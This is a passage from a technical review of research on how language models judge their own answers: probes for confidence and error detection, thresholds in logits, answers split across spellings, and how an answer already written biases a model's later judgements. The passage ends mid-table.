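Finally, the model had a chance to answer again, and its accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 percent. It changed 97 percent of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27 percent of those it had approved. About a third of these 856 changes produced a right answer. Neither the model's stated confidence nor the strength of its "yes" or "no" predicted which changes would succeed, and the line break predicted this only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.614.

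By the standard-error formula used earlier, 0.614 is about five standard errors above chance, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But it may not reflect much self-evaluation, because a classifier that used only the words and lengths of the questions and answers predicted whether the second answer was right with an AUROC of 0.585. The paper doesn't specify whether this was for the same 856 cases.

The gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the first prompt prohibited reasoning, while the second answers were often long and included some. Part of the improvement might have come from this reasoning rather than from the earlier judgement. A fair comparison would ask the same questions again and allow reasoning, but not show the model its first answer.

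### Other models and tasks

Kumaran and colleagues also found that the line break influenced Gemma's stated confidence when it gave a number from 0 to 100 and when it answered maths and multiple-choice questions. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, although steering had less effect on it.

The error-detection results also held in Qwen. It approved 95 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones, and the probe predicted which wrong answers it would reject with an AUROC of 0.917. Qwen's accuracy rose from 58.5 to 63.2 percent on the second attempt. In Gemma, the probe also predicted approvals on MNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The analysis covered only cases that Gemma had labelled "neutral", because Gemma hardly ever revised the other labels.

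The result was more complicated for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model that wrote out its reasoning before each trivia answer. Restoring or swapping the line break's state affected its stated confidence much as in Gemma, but replacing that state with an average had no more effect than the control. Probes suggest that the model had another source for this information, since stated confidence became easier to decode as the reasoning went on and was about as decodable at the last reasoning token as at the line break. At the confidence colon, the model could presumably use that earlier information directly. In a model like this, a signal could disappear from the post-answer position without the model losing access to it.

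### What the later judgement is about

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that the state at the line break mostly tracks whether the model will commit to its answer. A verdict in the sense used here should instead track whether the answer is correct. Gemma 4 31B answered 2,000 factual questions with four options each, then decided in a separate prompt whether to give its answer to a user or abstain. A probe on the state just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted that decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness at the same position reached 0.66. Gemma 3 27B showed a similar gap.

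The confidence that models stated showed the same pattern. In eight combinations of model and dataset, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. The post-answer state seems to hold a judgement about whether to stand by the answer, and that judgement is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct.

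For comparison, the study also tested probes at the end of the question, before the four options appeared. They scored 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. The judgement could have started to form while the model processed the options, so the comparison doesn't show that forming the judgement required a completed answer.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, raise a similar doubt with a different method. They took confident wrong answers from Qwen2.5-3B and replaced each with the right answer, another wording of it, a plausible wrong answer or an unrelated phrase. All four replacements reduced the model's preference for high confidence ratings by similar amounts, so in these cases the rating depended on which answer was in the text but hardly on whether it was true. However, they had selected cases where inserting the right answer lowered confidence. In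 other cases it raised confidence, so the finding doesn't apply to the model's ratings in general.

### Whether the forecast feeds the judgement

After answering, the model might judge its correctness by adjusting its earlier forecast for the question in light of the answer. It might instead ignore the forecast and compare the answer with the question afresh, or do some of each.

Gemma's judgement of an answer must depend on more than the forecast. Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma wrong answers written by another model for the same 1,929 questions. Gemma approved 31 percent of the plausible answers, 11 percent of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2 percent of the unrelated ones. Because the questions were the same in each condition, any forecast based on the question alone was also the same, so the differences in approval must come from the answers.

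The paper also argues that the judgement is independent of what the model knows about the question. For each question, the researchers sampled twenty answers and calculated the share that was right, which is a forecast target. They trained one probe to predict this share and another to predict approval, both from the line break's state at layer 30. The two probes' weight vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.007.

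Right angles between weight vectors don't make the scores independent, though. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two sets of weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the correlation between the scores is

$$\rho = \frac{w_1^{\top}\Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^{\top}\Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^{\top}\Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

Suppose a state has only two numbers, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 across questions. If one probe reads only the first number and another reads only the second, the probes have a cosine similarity of zero, but their scores have a correlation of 0.9. Even uncorrelated scores would not show that the model made the judgement without using the forecast, because it could have combined the forecast non-linearly with other information. The same caution applies to the nearly perpendicular directions that Kumaran found for abstention and correctness.

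In the error-detection study, adding the post-answer probe to a regression improved predictions of whether the model would change its answer, even when the regression already included the share of sampled answers that were right. That share is the forecast's target, so the later judgement must contain some information that the target doesn't, as we would expect if the judgement depends on the particular answer.

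Information about the question seems to contribute too. When the researchers scrambled the answers Qwen was judging, its sensitivity ($d'$) fell only from 1.44 to 0.83. They think the intact question still showed how hard it was, which was enough for Qwen to reject originally wrong answers more often than originally right ones. Gemma kept almost no sensitivity, but scrambling also made it lean strongly towards "no" whatever the question, so it may still use difficulty when it judges a readable answer.

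The experiment with supplied wrong answers also suggests that a forecast may still be readable after an answer. When Gemma replaced one of these answers, the probe at the line break predicted whether the replacement would be right, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.86. Success depends largely on whether Gemma already knew the answer, which is what a forecast predicts. The probe might have found the original forecast, a newly computed one, or just signs that the question was easy. The study had no matching probe before the answer, so it can't show whether any of the forecast was lost.

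The existing interventions can't distinguish between these possibilities. Swapping the line break's state moves everything in it, including any forecast. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer shows that the answer matters, but the answer's tokens have attended to the question and could pass on the forecast as well. Neither study blocked attention from the line break to the question. Even that would be inconclusive, because it would remove both the forecast and the question's content, which the model needs for a fresh evaluation.

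No experiment has shown what happens to the judgement when only the forecast changes and the question and answer stay the same. A claim that the forecast is transformed into the judgement would need that result. The closest experiment steered the model at the answer colon, but it used a direction for stated confidence and measured only the final rating, not the judgement at the line break.

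## How correct information can fail to reach the output

A model's hidden states can contain the right answer, or a judgement about an answer, without that information affecting what the model writes. The obscuring account covers several ways this can happen. The model converts the top layer's hidden state into a score for each token (the logits) and then uses those scores to choose a token, and either step can go wrong.

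In a *threshold fault*, the scores rank right and wrong cases well but all fall on the same side of the cut-off, and moving the cut-off should fix this. In a *selection fault*, the right answer has a large share of the probability, but that share is split among several spellings, so a wrong answer with only one spelling is chosen. Adding up the probabilities of the spellings should fix this. In a *routing fault*, the hidden state contains the right information but the scores depend on something else, and neither fix should work.

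### A threshold in the wrong place

The clearest example of a threshold fault comes from the yes-or-no task in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, read a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and had to say whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The other half each differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit, usually one that reversed its meaning. The model answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50 percent.

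A linear probe on the same model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The arguments took 30 logical forms, and each test used a form absent from the probe's training data.

They then looked at the model's own scores, using the margin between the two possible answers:

$$m(x) = z_{\text{YES}}(x) - z_{\text{NO}}(x)$$

Here $z$ is the logit of each word, and YES has the higher logit whenever $m$ is positive. The margin needs no training, and its AUROC was 0.887, so most of the information the probe detected had reached the model's logits. But every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered YES.

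Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 3.6 and 3.2, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.8 and 2.3. All four margins are positive, so the model outputs YES every time and is right only twice, even though the margins rank both valid conclusions above both invalid ones. A threshold of 3.0 instead of zero would make all four answers right. If the 3.2 and 2.8 were swapped, the AUROC would be 0.75 and no threshold would get more than three right, because moving the threshold doesn't change the ranking.

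For the real model, the researchers chose a threshold of about 2.93 using 29 of the logical forms and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every form. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid. The threshold has to be reset for each wording of the question, because accuracy was sometimes as low as 63 percent when the researchers used it with another wording.

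Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero and accuracy rose to 81.9 percent, while the AUROC hardly changed (0.880 to 0.893). Allowing up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2 percent, higher than with any threshold, so the reasoning probably also added information.

Some of the probe's success came from cues other than logic. With the premises removed, a probe still scored 0.817, because many of the edits made a conclusion implausible by itself. When the edit only swapped who did what to whom, that score dropped to 0.592, while a probe on the full prompt scored 0.915, so the hidden states did contain information about whether the conclusion followed. But the probe learned from labelled examples, and some of its lead over the untrained margin may come from plausibility cues.

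### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

The paper uses the margin and the probe together to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be uninformative:

| Situation | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | moving the threshold |
| Concealed | near 0.5 | high | reading the hidden states |
| Absent | low | low | neither |

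The failure in Qwen3-0.6B's verdicts on logic was mostly miscalibration, with a small part due to concealment. To test whether the method could also show that information was absent, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. The model again said YES every time. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little information to detect. With two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

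Calling information "absent" can only mean that the probes tried so far have not found it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* cites an experiment by Nadaf in which adding vectors to the hidden states steered the output in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model where three decoders had all failed to find the answer.

The concealed part shrinks in larger models of the same family:

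| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage is 0.008, and the confidence interval barely excludes zero. The paper also credits the fitted threshold with that model's rise from 84.8 to 94.2 percent, but the threshold contributed nothing. The model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 free replies, and restricting it to those two words was enough to reach 94.3 percent.

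A threshold might also explain why Gemma approved 68 percent of its wrong answers in the error-detection study. If its preference for "yes" is normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong answers, a threshold halfway between the two averages would approve only 21 percent of the wrong answers, but it would also reject 21 percent of the right ones. The chance that an approved answer is wrong would fall from 18 percent to about 8 percent. These are only rough estimates based on Gemma's approval rates for right and wrong answers.

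### A right answer split between spellings

Yeom and colleagues give an example of a selection fault where the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a total probability of 0.501 to tokens that can begin an accepted name for the cathedral, nearly all of it split among "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). The token "Mos", which begins a wrong answer, had 0.312. Greedy decoding picks the single most probable token, so the model wrote "Mos".

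Yeom and colleagues call an error a *commitment failure* if the model assigned a total probability of at least 0.2 to the tokens that can begin the right answer. Among instruction-tuned models, commitment failures made up 16 percent of errors in the smallest models, 41 percent in Qwen2.5-72B and 47 percent in Llama-3.1-70B. They conclude that larger models more often fail despite having the answer.

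But only about a fifth of these errors resemble the cathedral example. In the rest, the model's first token matches the right answer and the reply goes wrong later, as when it writes "Adam Lambert" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is poor evidence that the model nearly answered "Adam Smith". Errors in which the first token was already wrong rose from 2.9 percent of all errors in the smallest Qwen model to 6.0 percent in Qwen2.5-72B. Their number rose only from 81 to 114 out of 3,000 questions, and the share doubled partly because the larger model made fewer errors overall. In Llama the share rose from 3.3 to 10.2 percent.

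Differences in spelling explain very few of even these cases in large instruction-tuned models. When Yeom and colleagues added up the probabilities of different spellings before choosing an answer, they corrected 1.8 percent of the first-token errors in Qwen2.5-72B and 2.4 percent in Llama-3.1-70B, or about two and four questions out of 3,000. In these models, one spelling usually already has nearly all of the right answer's probability, but a wrong token has more.

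Instruction tuning seems to increase the probability that models assign to their wrong choices. In the first-token errors, the average probability of the wrong token rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the instruction-tuned Llama models, but stayed near 0.30 in base models. Instruction tuning doesn't explain why commitment failures are so common in large models, though, because the base versions of the two largest models had rates of 42 and 40 percent.

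Many of these errors may not involve a fault. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.57 and another 0.35, and that these probabilities are accurate. The less probable answer will be right in 35 percent of such cases. Each of those cases counts as a commitment failure, although the model made the best choice its information allowed. To show that something kept the model from giving the right answer, one would have to show that such second choices are right more often than their probabilities imply. Yeom and colleagues' own results make this doubtful for the smaller models. In seven instruction-tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters, the total probability of the right answer's first tokens differed from the actual success rate by only 2 to 10 percentage points on average.

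### When the output follows the wrong information

Language models sometimes give a wrong answer even when the prompt states the right one. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) call these errors *procedural hallucinations* in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. One of their prompts sets KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and then asks for KEY1. The possible values are a set of about 50 common words. They call it a gating error when the model writes something outside this set, and a binding error when it chooses the wrong word from the set.

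With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 20 percent of the time, and 64 percent of its errors were binding errors. A linear probe on the last layer recovered the right word in 74 percent of those binding errors, compared with 2 percent for guessing. This was the highest recovery rate of the four settings. With 512 tokens of filler, the rate fell to 39 percent. In a harder task, where one key took several values in turn and the model had to give the first, the probe recovered the word in 35 percent of binding errors with 256 tokens of filler and 12 percent with 512.

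Karim and colleagues conclude that the answer is present but not routed to the output. A counterexample in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows why a successful probe isn't enough to establish this. Suppose the right choice $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the hidden state contains $Z$ exactly, and the model gives the two options these scores:

$$S = (0,\; Z-2)$$

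The second score is always −2 or −1, so the model always chooses option 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the hidden state gives the right answer in every case the model gets wrong. But $Z$ can also be read exactly from the second score, and adding 1.5 to that score would make every answer right. The errors therefore come from the threshold, not from any loss of information about $Z$ between the hidden state and the scores.

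Something similar might have happened with the keys, if words near the end of the prompt get a fixed bonus. A second decoder trained on the scores of the 50 words would help show whether it did. If it recovered the right word as often as the probe did, the information must have reached the scores.

Accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. Karim and colleagues measure how much of the available information the model uses with the ratio

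$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}$$

where $V$ is the right word, $H$ the hidden state and $Y$ the model's choice among the 50 words. They say that a high error rate implies low used information, $I(V;Y)$, but the inequality they cite only sets a minimum for it. A model that always chose the next word in the list would be wrong every time, although its output would identify the right word perfectly.

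When the letters "B" and "A" replaced YES and NO in the logic experiment, the margin of the model with 4 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt. It almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones. Moving the threshold could not help, but reversing the answers would have made nearly all of them right.

In the test with keys, Qwen2.5-3B answered none of 400 questions correctly with 1,024 tokens of filler, but it answered 399 correctly when the prompt restated the right value every 128 tokens. The model could therefore follow the question, and it failed because of the distance. But the second prompt supplies the answer again, so this result doesn't show that the information in the original hidden state was in a form the model could use.

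The best evidence of a pure routing fault, in which a model has the right information but doesn't use it in its output, comes from much smaller models in *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026). The right attribute could be decoded almost perfectly from some of these models throughout training. Yet their output followed the wrong part of the input in up to 87 percent of the cases where the right part would have led to a different output. Changing the wrong part changed the output, which confirmed that the models depended on it.

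### A signal to abstain that is too weak

The competing information can also be a general tendency to answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. An example of the latter is a question about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Before the model wrote anything, they compared its highest score for a token that begins an answer with its highest score for one that begins a reply such as "I don't know":

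$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of tokens that begin such replies, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the rest of the vocabulary. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then did in 97.6 percent of cases. $\Delta$ distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable ones.

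$\Delta$ splits into a contribution from each attention head and feed-forward layer, because their outputs add up in the hidden state. Nguyen and colleagues trained an adjustable gate on each component to find the ones that matter, typically about 5 percent of them. Components that favour answering tended to come in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because the late signal to abstain is too weak to overcome the earlier push to answer.

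Their interventions support this only in part. Making the abstention components up to three times as strong reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but increased the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. The two error rates changed by nearly the same amount in opposite directions, as they would if the threshold had shifted. Removing the components that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more often, so the label doesn't describe their effect very well.

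Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of these components. Its accuracy at deciding whether to answer was 81.4 percent, 12.2 points higher than that of the sign of $\Delta$. A better threshold on $\Delta$ would probably account for only about 2 of those points, if margins are normally distributed and the two kinds of question are equally common. An identical classifier trained on randomly chosen components did no better than $\Delta$. Adding the contributions together therefore seems to discard some information about whether to answer. The study left out wrong answers to answerable questions, so it isn't known whether the same components could be used to detect those.

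### Answers that a model ranks first but never writes

A model might also have information about the right answer that its output probabilities conceal. To test this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the right answer if it had not come up. For each question they then measured

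$$K = \text{share of (right, wrong) pairs in which the right answer scores higher}$$

The study compared a linear probe, which reads the hidden state after a question and a proposed answer, with scores based on output probabilities, including the probability of the answer and P(True). The probe had the highest average $K$ in every combination of model and question type. On average, its $K$ was 40 percent higher in relative terms than that of the best output score, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The lead was 14 percent in Llama, 48 percent in Mistral and 57 percent in Gemma. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5 percent.

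One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The list had two right answers and four wrong ones, so there were eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer had the higher probability in three pairs, the higher P(True) in five and the higher probe score in all eight.

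A misplaced threshold can't explain these results, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking of answers to one question. Training might explain some of the gap, since the probe was trained on labelled examples and the output scores were not. But the training and test questions covered different people and products, so the probe can't simply have learned the facts it was tested on.

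For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random ranking would do the same. A random ranking would put the right answer first a fifth of the time if there were four distinct wrong answers, but only about 1 percent of the time if there were a hundred. A useful control would add a plausible wrong answer that the model had also never produced and count how often the probe ranked it first.

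Choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy modestly, from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. When the list always included the right answer, accuracy rose to 32.0 percent. The probe can rank the right answer highest only if it is on the list, and these models often don't generate it.

### Whether the probe does the calculation

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and read its hidden state at the equals sign. Half of the 800 sums in their dataset were ones the model got wrong. They trained one set of probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer and another to predict that of the right answer. In the last layers, both sets were more than 90 percent accurate. Because the task is arithmetic, though, the second set might have found the right answer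 by computing it.

Their simplest successful probe treats the digits as points on a circle. It projects the hidden state $h$ onto two learned directions and converts the angle into a digit:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\mathrm{atan2}\big(w_1^{\top}h,\; w_2^{\top}h\big)$$

An ordinary linear probe that fits the digit as a number along a straight line failed.

The hidden state at the equals sign also contains information about the two numbers being added. A flexible probe could in principle compute the sum from them, even if the model had never computed the right result. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 5, where probes could already read each digit of both numbers with 88 to 100 percent accuracy. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have predicted the right answer there too, but they could only do so in much later layers.

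This makes the objection less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the later layers may rearrange the digits in a way that makes it easier for a probe to finish the sum. The researchers conclude only that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result that the model fails to decode fully.

Other arithmetic errors show no sign of a hidden right answer. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), models had to recall two numbers and add them. When DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 got the sum wrong, the two numbers were still recoverable from the hidden states, but the correct sum was almost entirely missing. It appeared among the leading candidates 10 to 16 times more often when the models answered correctly. In the wrong cases, the models had failed to compute the sum, so neither a better threshold nor a different route could have recovered it.

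### Having the right answer and detecting an error

Most of the evidence in this section concerns whether a model has the right answer, which is different from whether it has information that its own answer is wrong. The studies of spelling, keys, hidden facts and sums all looked for the right answer inside a model that had given, or might give, a wrong one. They did not look for a prediction of whether the model would answer correctly, or a judgment of whether it had.

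A system that has the right answer can detect an error in its output only if it compares the two. Several of Sun and colleagues' detectors decode the right digit and the model's digit separately, and report an error if they differ. These detectors were about as accurate as one trained directly on correctness, and most were above 90 percent. But an outside program made the comparison, and the results don't show that the model makes it too.

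Detecting an error also doesn't supply the right answer, which may be partly why steering corrected none of the wrong answers in Roy and colleagues' experiment. Gekhman and colleagues similarly point out that in earlier studies that classified single statements as true or false, a probe could succeed by detecting uncertainty. When Sun and colleagues used their detector to flag 178 wrong steps in word problems and asked the model to redo them, it corrected at most 21 (11.8 percent).

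This distinction is hard to see in questions with two possible answers, because ruling out YES leaves only NO. The threshold experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can have a usable verdict on a proposed conclusion and fail to express it. It doesn't show that the same happens when a model judges its own open-ended answer.

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) tested models that process images and text by asking them which items in a set belonged to the solution. Before the models answered, probes could identify the correct items from their hidden states more accurately than they could predict from the same states whether the answer would be right. A probe that finds much of the right answer may therefore give little warning that the model is about to make a mistake.

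## How an answer already written changes later judgements

Once a model has written an answer, every later position can attend to the answer as well as the question. The answer then competes with whatever the model had computed beforehand, which could be one reason Gemma approved 68 percent of its own wrong answers.

Suppose sampling produces "The Puranas" although the model slightly favours "The Vedas", and a user then asks for a final answer. In the simplest case, the question and the written answer each add a term to the log-odds of the two replies:

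$$\log\frac{P(\text{Vedas})}{P(\text{Puranas})} = s_Q + s_A$$

If the question contributes $s_Q = 1$, the model says "Vedas" 73 percent of the time when it sees no earlier answer. A written answer that contributes $s_A = -3$ brings the total to −2 and the share down to 12 percent. The question still contributes 1, so removing the answer returns the share to 73 percent. Real models may not add contributions this simply, but the example shows how a written answer can outweigh a doubt that is still present in the model.

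Training on human text would naturally give a model a large $s_A$, because an answer and the sentences after it usually agree in such text. A large $s_A$ is harder to justify as a use of evidence, since an answer that the model chose greedily follows from the question and adds nothing to what the question already implies about correctness. Yet *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models became more certain of their choices after seeing earlier answers in the context, both with right answers and with wrong ones picked at random.

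### Errors that models defend

The best-known early evidence comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime or whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No". ChatGPT was right 40 percent of the time and GPT-4 only 17 percent, and they followed their wrong answers with false justifications. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. In a new session, it correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9677. When asked about their own false claims in new sessions, ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of them and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. The paper uses the term *hallucination snowballing* for this pattern of justifying a wrong answer with claims the model can reject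 separately.

The proposed explanation is that these questions need more steps of calculation than a transformer can do before it writes its first token, so the model has to guess and then continues in a way that fits the guess. Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all errors on one of the three sets of questions and most on the other two.

So the models probably didn't have the right answer when they wrote "Yes" or "No". The written answer overrode their ability to judge the supporting claim. The rejection rates may slightly overstate this ability, because they cover only false claims, and a model that tends to answer "no" would reject many of those anyway.

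Newer models also build on their own errors, but it is less clear that they know the right answer. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers to obscure factual questions from GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B. In each answer, the model had stated a wrong fact and built on it without correcting it. When the researchers replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 percent. However, substituting a different wrong fact reduced further errors about as much, and when asked the question by itself, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases. The written fact affected what followed, but it was not preventing the models from giving a right answer that they could otherwise have given.

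This result has two weaknesses. The researchers chose these answers because more errors had followed the first, so almost any change to the text might have reduced the error rate. They also asked the models for the right fact, whereas Zhang and colleagues had asked whether a false claim was true. A model may be able to reject "the Puranas" without recalling "the Vedas", so the models in the newer study could still have had some information that what they wrote might be wrong.

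*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured how errors cluster in longer responses from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), an unsupported claim was 1.28 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the largest (8 billion), it was 2.85 times as likely. Hard topics produce such clusters even if earlier errors have no influence. Among responses with both kinds of claim, the ratios fell to 1.08 and 1.71. Excluding the other responses removes the topics on which a model got everything right or everything wrong, but the remaining topics still differ in difficulty.

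### What one written word changes

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) isolated the effect of a single answer on the next one. He wrote six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Pairing the questions about each subject in both orders gave 3,600 pairs. For each pair, he inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply to the first question and measured the log-odds of it answering "Yes" to the second. The effect is the log-odds after an inserted "Yes" minus the log-odds after an inserted "No".

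The two conversations differ in only one token, and all hidden states before that token are identical, so any difference in the second reply must come from the first answer. In 21 of the 22 open-weight models, the first answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the other model, Qwen3-0.6B, the change was 71 points.

A first "Yes" didn't always make a second "Yes" more likely. Some of the opposite effects are reasonable, since a game that counts as a sport is less likely to be "mainly a hobby". But the meaning of the questions can't explain why the effect changed with the prompt in one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. There, a first "Yes" made a second one more likely in 12 percent of pairs when the prompt described an opinion survey, and in 81 percent when it described a helpful assistant.

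To see what the answer changes inside the model, Armstrong subtracted the hidden state at "No" from the hidden state at "Yes" for each question. He calls the result a *commitment direction*. The more similar the directions of two questions were, the more strongly the first answer pushed the second the same way, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.85. He then averaged the directions into one shared direction $u$ and removed the information along it:

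$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot u - m)\,u$$

This sets the component of $h$ along $u$ to a fixed average $m$, regardless of which answer is in the text. Doing so at every position across a band of layers left at most 17 percent of the effect in any model. Removing a random direction instead left between 75 and 106 percent in the instruction-tuned models.

One direction therefore carries most of the influence, but it is not specific to earlier answers. Even with a gentler version of the edit that left the first token of the text unchanged, three of the 19 instruction-tuned models reversed between 22 and 40 percent of their answers to questions asked on their own. The direction seems to include part of a general tendency to say yes or no.

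An effect near zero also means only that the model now gives the same second reply after "Yes" as after "No". That reply may still differ from the one it would give without a first answer. The commitment direction is a good candidate for the competing signal in the obscuring account. Researchers would have to confirm this by showing that removing the direction makes judgements more accurate, but these questions about opinions and categories weren't designed to measure accuracy.

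### How much the first token decides

Akarlar (*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, 2026) argues that a model commits to a right or wrong answer almost as soon as it starts writing. He had Qwen2.5-1.5B complete 61 prompts twenty times each with sampling. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were right and at least two were wrong. "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", for example, got three right completions (Naypyidaw) and seventeen wrong ones, such as Yangon. Right and wrong completions of the same prompt had identical probabilities for the first token. For the second token, the probabilities differed in 23 of the 25 prompts analysed.

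Much of this follows from the method. The same prompt always produces the same hidden states, and once the first tokens differ, the probabilities for the next token will usually differ too, even if the first token has nothing to do with correctness. The first token does determine whether the answer is correct when it begins the name of a city, but the timing alone doesn't show that this is true in general.

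Akarlar's main evidence comes from activation patching just after the first token. Copying a hidden state from a wrong run into a correct run of the same prompt made the output wrong in up to 87.5 percent of trials, depending on the layer. The reverse patch corrected the output in at most 33.3 percent of trials. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5 and 16.0 percent. He concludes that a model can easily go wrong and then has difficulty recovering.

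The experiment is too small to support this, because each rate comes from eight prompts with three trials each. The paper also gives the repair rate for the same layer and step as 12.5, 20.8, 29.2 and 33.3 percent in different places, a spread as large as the effect.

A more serious problem is that the corruption result has no control. Without any patch, only 10.4 percent of new samples were right, and the rest were wrong or impossible to classify. A corruption rate of 68.5 percent is unremarkable if these prompts usually go wrong anyway. Patching a right run with the state from another right run would show how much of the damage comes from the wrong run's state, but Akarlar reports such controls only for repairs.

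He also trained a probe at the pre-answer position to predict each prompt's share of wrong completions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual shares across all the prompts, but the correlation was not statistically significant within any of the three largest categories. The probe was therefore mostly distinguishing types of prompt, such as those that mention an invented scientific theory.

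Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *On the Tip of the Tongue* that the first token matters. They supplied the first token of the right answer to 16 models with up to 72 billion parameters. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers have at least two tokens.

The starting token itself reveals part of the answer, so a test in four models compared right starts with wrong starts of the same kind and similar probability. A right start changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer in 74 percent of cases and a wrong start in 78 percent, so the model usually followed the token whether it was right or wrong. Yet the model was more certain of its next tokens after the right start in 67 percent of questions, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A wrong start could therefore change the answer and still leave some sign of the error.

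### When the stated answer contradicts the reasoning

A written answer can also outweigh correct reasoning that is still in the text. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models grade-school maths problems with complete, correct solutions, except that the last line stated a wrong answer, and then asked for the answer. The table shows how often the models answered correctly with the original and the altered last line, and how often they repeated the wrong answer.

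| Model | Correct, right last line | Correct, wrong last line | Repeated the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Phi-4 14B | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 52% | 48% |
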